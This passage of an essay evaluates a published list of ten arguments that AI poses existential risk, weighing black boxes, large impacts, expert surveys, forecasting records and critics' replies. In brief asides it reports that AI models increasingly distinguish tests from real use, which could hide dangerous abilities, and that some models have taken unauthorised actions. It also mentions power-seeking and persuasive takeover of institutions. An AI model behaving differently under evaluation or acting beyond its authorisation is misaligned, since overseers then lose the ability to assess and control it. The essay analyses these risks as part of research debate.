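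Hammond and colleagues also point out that aligning each AI system with its owner is not enough to prevent conflict if the owners' interests differ. The argument from multi-agent dynamics could therefore still hold even if developers solved alignment, the central problem in the argument about non-aligned agents. But Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely leave out the potential benefits of having many AI agents, including help with cooperation. Their work shows how things could go wrong, but not whether AI makes competition worse overall.

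AI Impacts' other objection is that it knows of no case where competition led to an outcome as bad as an existential catastrophe. This is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would be around to record a case in which humanity had died out. Still, the competition argument needs to show why everyone would end up dead or powerless rather than just worse off, and the list doesn't do this.

### Powerful black boxes

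People have usually understood the technologies they built. According to the wiki page by Grace and colleagues, this isn't true of "AI systems developed in 2024", which developers made by starting with a random system and repeatedly adjusting it until it behaved as they wanted. Such a system is more likely to do something undesirable than one that people understand, and if it is powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

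Developers still train their systems in this way, but they now understand more about what training produces. An AI model of this kind is a network of simple units called neurons. Researchers had long thought that single neurons often mix unrelated concepts, which would make the network very hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this is mostly wrong. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Some neurons only seem to mix unrelated concepts because their job has grown. For example, one that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

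In November, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic found something similar by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John", as in the program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

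*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict text almost as well as usual. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron has a clear job, anyone trying to understand a whole model has to follow far more of them at once as models grow.

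Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, though some probably would.

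Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on understanding models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less by reading what the models write. The premise about 2024 is partly out of date, because researchers can now say what many of a model's parts do, though they still cannot explain most of what a leading model does as a whole.

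Grace and Young also question whether it is so unusual to develop technology without understanding it. Drug developers often rely on trial and error, and people bred crops and livestock for thousands of years before they knew about genes. AI Impacts replies that medicine would often kill patients by accident if doctors weren't cautious, and illustrates the entry with a clinical trial, in which a few volunteers take a new drug before millions of patients do. AI is harder to test this way. A drug works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

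Even if the premises are all true, poor understanding of a system is very weak evidence about how much harm it could do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the harm it could do was limited to the people who took it. Nuclear weapons are among the most dangerous things people have made, even though physicists understand them very well. If we don't understand a system, we have less reason to be confident that it is safe, but how bad a failure would be depends on how powerful the system is and what people let it control. The entry mentions power only in its last step, as a condition, so the case for a catastrophe has to come from one of the other arguments.

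### Large impacts

The argument from large impacts is the most general of the ten. AI will have very large effects relative to the scale of human society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts illustrates it with replicas of Columbus's ships. His 1492 voyage changed many aspects of life on both sides of the Atlantic and was catastrophic for the peoples of the Americas.

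The longer page instead concludes that AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. AI Impacts argues in five steps that advanced AI will probably have an unusually large effect on humanity's long-term course, that developments with larger effects are more worth influencing, other things being equal, and that AI currently looks possible to influence. The page had the same conclusion when AI Impacts (2021) first published it, under a title that described the argument as one for existential risk.

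A development can be worth influencing without being dangerous. Even if AI were certain to go well, it might be worth making it go better. A danger can also be real but impossible to influence. Ben Garfinkel, whom Ngo cites for this argument, noted that people may have had no feasible way to improve the long-term effects of the industrial revolution. Ngo guesses that AI will be easier to influence, because it will develop faster and so fewer people will hold power during the transition. None of this is relevant to the list's version, which is only about risk. The 2021 page therefore does not support the step the list depends on, from large effects to large risks.

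Grace and Young's main objection to that step uses the example of electricity. Stopping electricity production would be terrible, so continuing it has an enormous effect by comparison. Yet nobody thinks power companies are an existential risk for this reason. The example shows that the size of an effect depends on what we compare it with and how much we group together. The list doesn't say what the world without AI would be like. It also groups a great many technologies together as "AI", and almost anything looks important if the group is large enough.

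A defender could say that the rule is about large changes, and that continuing to produce electricity keeps the world much as it is, whereas AI would make it very different. This answers the example, but the rule still has a mixed record. The arrival of electricity was also a large change, as were farming and the industrial revolution. Some large changes, such as Columbus's voyage, have been disastrous for particular peoples, but humanity has survived all of them.

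Another objection is that tiny events can also have huge effects. A butterfly's wingbeat might eventually cause a storm, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house. This objection is easier to answer, because leaving the house is about as likely to prevent a distant disaster as to cause one, so the possible effects give no reason to stay in. The effects people expect from AI are less random, and some are plainly dangerous.

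AI Impacts suggests that reasoning from the size of an effect works better for dismissing trivial questions than for ranking important ones. It can show that choosing a flavour of jam isn't worth half an hour, but it is much worse for comparing work on AI with work on making institutions function well, because both matter a great deal and one person's contribution to either is probably tiny.

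## Expert opinion as evidence, and how readers judged the list

The last argument on the list is that people should take the danger from AI seriously because those best placed to judge it do. Grace and Young have in mind AI researchers, forecasting experts, experts on AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. They say the median members of these groups often give human extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, for example 0.4% to 5%. The argument has no account of how a catastrophe would happen, so its strength depends entirely on the judgement of the people surveyed.

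### The surveys behind the range

The 5% comes from AI Impacts' own survey of researchers, described in detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 15% of working email addresses. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but within each group the people who worried about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

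The survey had several versions of its question about extinction, each given to a random subset of respondents. One version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so many put the risk at twice that median or higher.

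Many of the researchers saw both benefits and dangers in AI. About two-thirds thought that if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the outcome was more likely to be good than bad. But nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The 0.4% matches a result from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran in 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The two groups still disagreed after several months of making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts.

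The range on the list therefore combines answers to different questions. The tournament's figures are for extinction by 2100, while the survey's 5% also includes disempowerment and has no deadline. Some of the gap between 0.4% and 5% may come from the questions rather than who answered them.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey of researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* about the survey still described the results as "coming soon". Other surveys have asked about related outcomes.

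In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for two scenarios. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters said the risk was higher in the second scenario because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is similar to the reasoning in the argument from speed. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly happened.

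*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey was between 40% and 60%.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
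| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The Harvard figure mostly reflects who attended, since people who go to an event about existential risk are likely to be worried already. The same problem affects the experts on AI risk whom Grace and Young count among the best judges, because worried people are more likely to choose that career. Surveying AI researchers in general reduces this problem, but many of them may be giving opinions about arguments they have never read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

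Experts' high estimates of the risk of "catastrophe" can also be weak evidence about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing much changed. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

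Adding respondents provides little extra evidence if they all draw on the same sources. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements, since they probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. The same may be true of people to a lesser extent, since they also read those polls.

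### Can these groups forecast?

Grace and Young's only objection to the argument is that most of these groups have not shown skill at forecasting, and that none, to their knowledge, has done so for speculative events more than five years away. Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since been settled, which allows a test of the forecasters' skill over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled.

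Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes of the Olympiad and three tests of language models, and experts gave 24.6%.

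The experts' 3% for extinction is not clearly more trustworthy than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters who did better on them did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The experts also expected too much of other technologies. For example, they expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that current trends would continue.

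A more worried group has done better on AI in particular. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests related to AI research. But these were forecasts about the next year, and predicting a test score is very different from predicting how a civilisation will cope with superhuman AI.

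AI researchers' longer forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be close together. The forecast for tasks also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If forecasts about timing are this unstable, we shouldn't put much weight on the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues say that the predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

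The objection therefore still stands, and the tournament's next batch of questions will not be settled until 2030. But poor forecasting is no reason to think the risk is small. If the experts are wrong, the true risk could be higher than they think as easily as lower, and people who underestimated AI progress may have underestimated its dangers too. Expert opinion is a reasonable basis for paying attention to the question, but not for choosing a particular probability.

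### The people quoted

Grace and Young also appeal to opinion by naming people who have discussed the arguments favourably. In *Request for AI risk quotes*, Young asked the public for proponents of five arguments that lacked them: the two about loss of control, and those about multi-agent dynamics, large impacts and black boxes. When the list was published, it had at least one name for each of the first four, but none for black boxes.

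Young looked for people to fit arguments already on the list, so a name beside an argument doesn't show that the argument is widely held. He estimated an 80% chance that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. If that estimate is right, we should expect about four of the post's twenty attributions to be wrong.

Three of the quotations are a poor fit. For multi-agent dynamics, AI Impacts quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that a model seems to confirm that machine intelligence has "Malthusian implications for population and wages". "Malthusian" means that the population grows until wages are only just enough to live on. This is an example of competition making the competitors worse off, which is the argument's first premise. But low wages are not an existential catastrophe, and Hanson doesn't mention one in the quoted sentence. The AI Impacts list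 on the wiki names nobody for this argument.

The passage from Yoshua Bengio about catastrophic tools reports no strong evidence of the danger at the time. It mentions that "some experts" are worried but doesn't endorse their concern. On the same page, AI Impacts has a much better quotation from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries that AI will greatly increase the number of people able to "wreak havoc".

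For the argument from speed, AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's point that if highly capable agents arrive soon after the first warning signs, people will have less time to learn from those signs. This supports the claim that faster change leaves people with less control. However, Carlsmith was writing about AI systems that seek power, and treated speed as making them more dangerous. The quoted passage doesn't show that Carlsmith thinks speed alone could make people lose control of the future.

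### Votes from readers and the public

Grace and Young invited readers to vote on every argument. On LessWrong, they asked "do you find this argument compelling?" and offered four possible responses. The post has no final tally, but the argument from expert opinion evidently ranked last at one point, because a reader who thought it "obviously good" asked why others disliked it.

One reply was that AI experts had a poor record, because they had mostly dismissed the possibility of artificial general intelligence, and a few years earlier one could have made a good case that they agreed there was no risk. Another was that their expertise in building systems doesn't qualify them to predict the effects of future discoveries. The reader who had asked the question answered that the experts might not have agreed that AI was risky, so their agreement was important evidence, especially from those outside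 the community of people already worried.

Others complained that expert opinion doesn't help solve the problem, since a researcher can't learn from it what mathematics to do, or a politician which policy would work. This is true, but an opinion can be good evidence without being useful in that way. A better explanation for the low ranking is that many LessWrong readers already know the arguments that persuaded the experts, so the experts' agreement adds little for them. Someone who has never studied the subject has more reason to rely on expert opinion.

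One reader wanted the poll to measure how far each argument should move a person's estimate of the risk. The obvious method is to ask how much each argument multiplies the odds, but according to another comment, the answers could not simply be combined, because the arguments are not independent. Suppose someone starts with a 0.1% estimate, or odds of 1 to 999, and thinks each of the ten arguments doubles the odds. If the arguments were all independent evidence, the odds would double ten times, to 1,024 to 999, for an estimate of just over 50%. If all ten were versions of the same evidence, the odds would double once, for an estimate of about 0.2%. Expert opinion is especially easy to count twice, because many experts formed their opinions by thinking about the other nine arguments.

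Grace and Young also tried the arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. As *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* explains, each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. Their median first estimate was 11%, higher than the AI researchers' median. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them.

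Expert opinion did worst here too, although people often cite it in public to justify concern. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed, all of which involve familiar human activities getting out of control. But the ranking is not very reliable, because few people read each argument. If the 500 people were divided evenly, only about 45 read each one, so a typical argument raised nine people's estimates and lowered about seven.

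Some people read a "control" argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. They rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. This makes it hard to know what they meant by "compelling", so the polls of readers, which used the same word, are also hard to interpret.

Objections had a clearer effect. In the small first round, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When Grace and Young removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

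### Criticisms of the list

The quality of the objections therefore matters, and one LessWrong reader found them "consistently bad", as if Grace and Young hadn't been talking to good critics. The reader suggested several replacements. The best, on multi-agent dynamics, is that AI could make arms control easier. Countries often fail to agree on arms control because they can't check that others are keeping their promises, and inspectors might leak military secrets. AI could spot forbidden weapons in satellite images, and an AI inspector whose design was open to everyone could look inside a weapons programme and report only treaty violations. This objection is stronger than the one on the list, which is only that the effect of AI on competition is unclear, because it gives a way in which AI could make dangerous races less likely.

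The same reader doubted that competition in AI would be intense, since a few similar companies in one American state had most of the influence. This objection is less convincing, because two developers are enough for a race, and having few competitors may make each one more anxious about losing.

Another reader was worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well. The reader's own reasons included AI that improves itself, AI persuasive enough to take over institutions, and the fact that recent progress had surprised people. Neither self-improvement nor persuasion has its own entry, but the longer wiki pages describe both as ways for AI systems to gain power or influence over decisions. They are perhaps better treated as parts of the existing arguments than as new ones, but someone who read only the post would miss them.

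A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised the more basic problem that the list doesn't distinguish between possible and likely risks. The reader had voted on whether catastrophe was likely and so had often answered no, but a 5% estimate is clearly not meant to show that catastrophe is likely. Most of the entries could support either a 5% or a 90% chance of extinction, and the difference affects what people should do. A 5% chance would justify a great deal of work on safety, while a 90% chance might justify stopping AI development altogether.

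In another comment on the blog, a reader said that at least half of the arguments were poorly defined, and that a classification of risks should show how the remedies differ. The list doesn't do this, although its categories would allow it. For instance, giving AI systems the right goals would help with non-aligned agents, but would not stop a small group of people from using obedient systems to impose their own ideals.

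### A reply to all ten

The longest response, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, came from an AI researcher. The researcher accepts that sufficiently powerful AI could be an existential risk, but thinks the danger is far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue.

In the reply, the researcher treats the argument about non-aligned agents as the central one and agrees with it in principle. The main objection is that a system only has to be as aligned as it is powerful, so a chatbot that can't take actions is harmless however bad its goals are. The researcher also fully accepts the argument from human non-alignment, and favours openly available AI because it would prevent any one group from having all the power. That remedy conflicts with the argument from catastrophic tools, since it would also give dangerous groups better access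 to AI.

Several other arguments strike the researcher as being about technology in general. The researcher's reasoning is that AI multiplies whatever people do, so anyone can say it will multiply something bad and call that an existential risk. This is a fair criticism of the entry on large impacts, which gives no reason to expect those impacts to be harmful. It is a weaker criticism of the entry on catastrophic tools, because defences may lag behind such tools.

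On black boxes, the researcher argues that engineers can build an engine without knowing how each atom of gas behaves. But engineers have reliable laws for how gases behave in bulk, and nobody has comparable laws for what a powerful AI system will do in a new situation.

In the comments, one reader asked whether the "foreseeable future" meant three years or a thousand, and pointed out that AI methods had changed completely over the previous twenty years. Another compared the advice to carry on for now with saying in early March 2020 that it was fine to go out for drinks. The response was that the same reasoning would have justified stopping AI research in the 1950s. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks exponential growth alone is a reason to stop, but it doesn't help decide when caution should begin. The example of the harmless chatbot has also quickly become outdated, since OpenAI's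 models have taken unauthorised actions.

The researcher had also doubted that people would let machines make their decisions, because of human pride. A reader replied that pride might not matter. If a chief executive overruled an AI adviser and was wrong, shareholders would trust the adviser more the next time, and competition would push other companies the same way. The argument from inferiority depends on people handing over decisions, and this reply adds a missing explanation of what would overcome their reluctance.

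### Other maps of the subject

Bales and colleagues review only two arguments. For the one about power-seeking, they ask whether AI systems would seek power, whether they could get it and whether this would lead to catastrophe. Readers who want to know if that argument works will learn more from their review than from the four statements on the list, but the list covers a wider range of reasons to worry.

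*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is closer to what the reader who asked about remedies wanted. Its experts judged how severe each of the 24 risks was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A government deciding where to start would probably find these ratings more useful than Grace and Young's list, though the ratings alone don't show whether the experts had good reasons for them.
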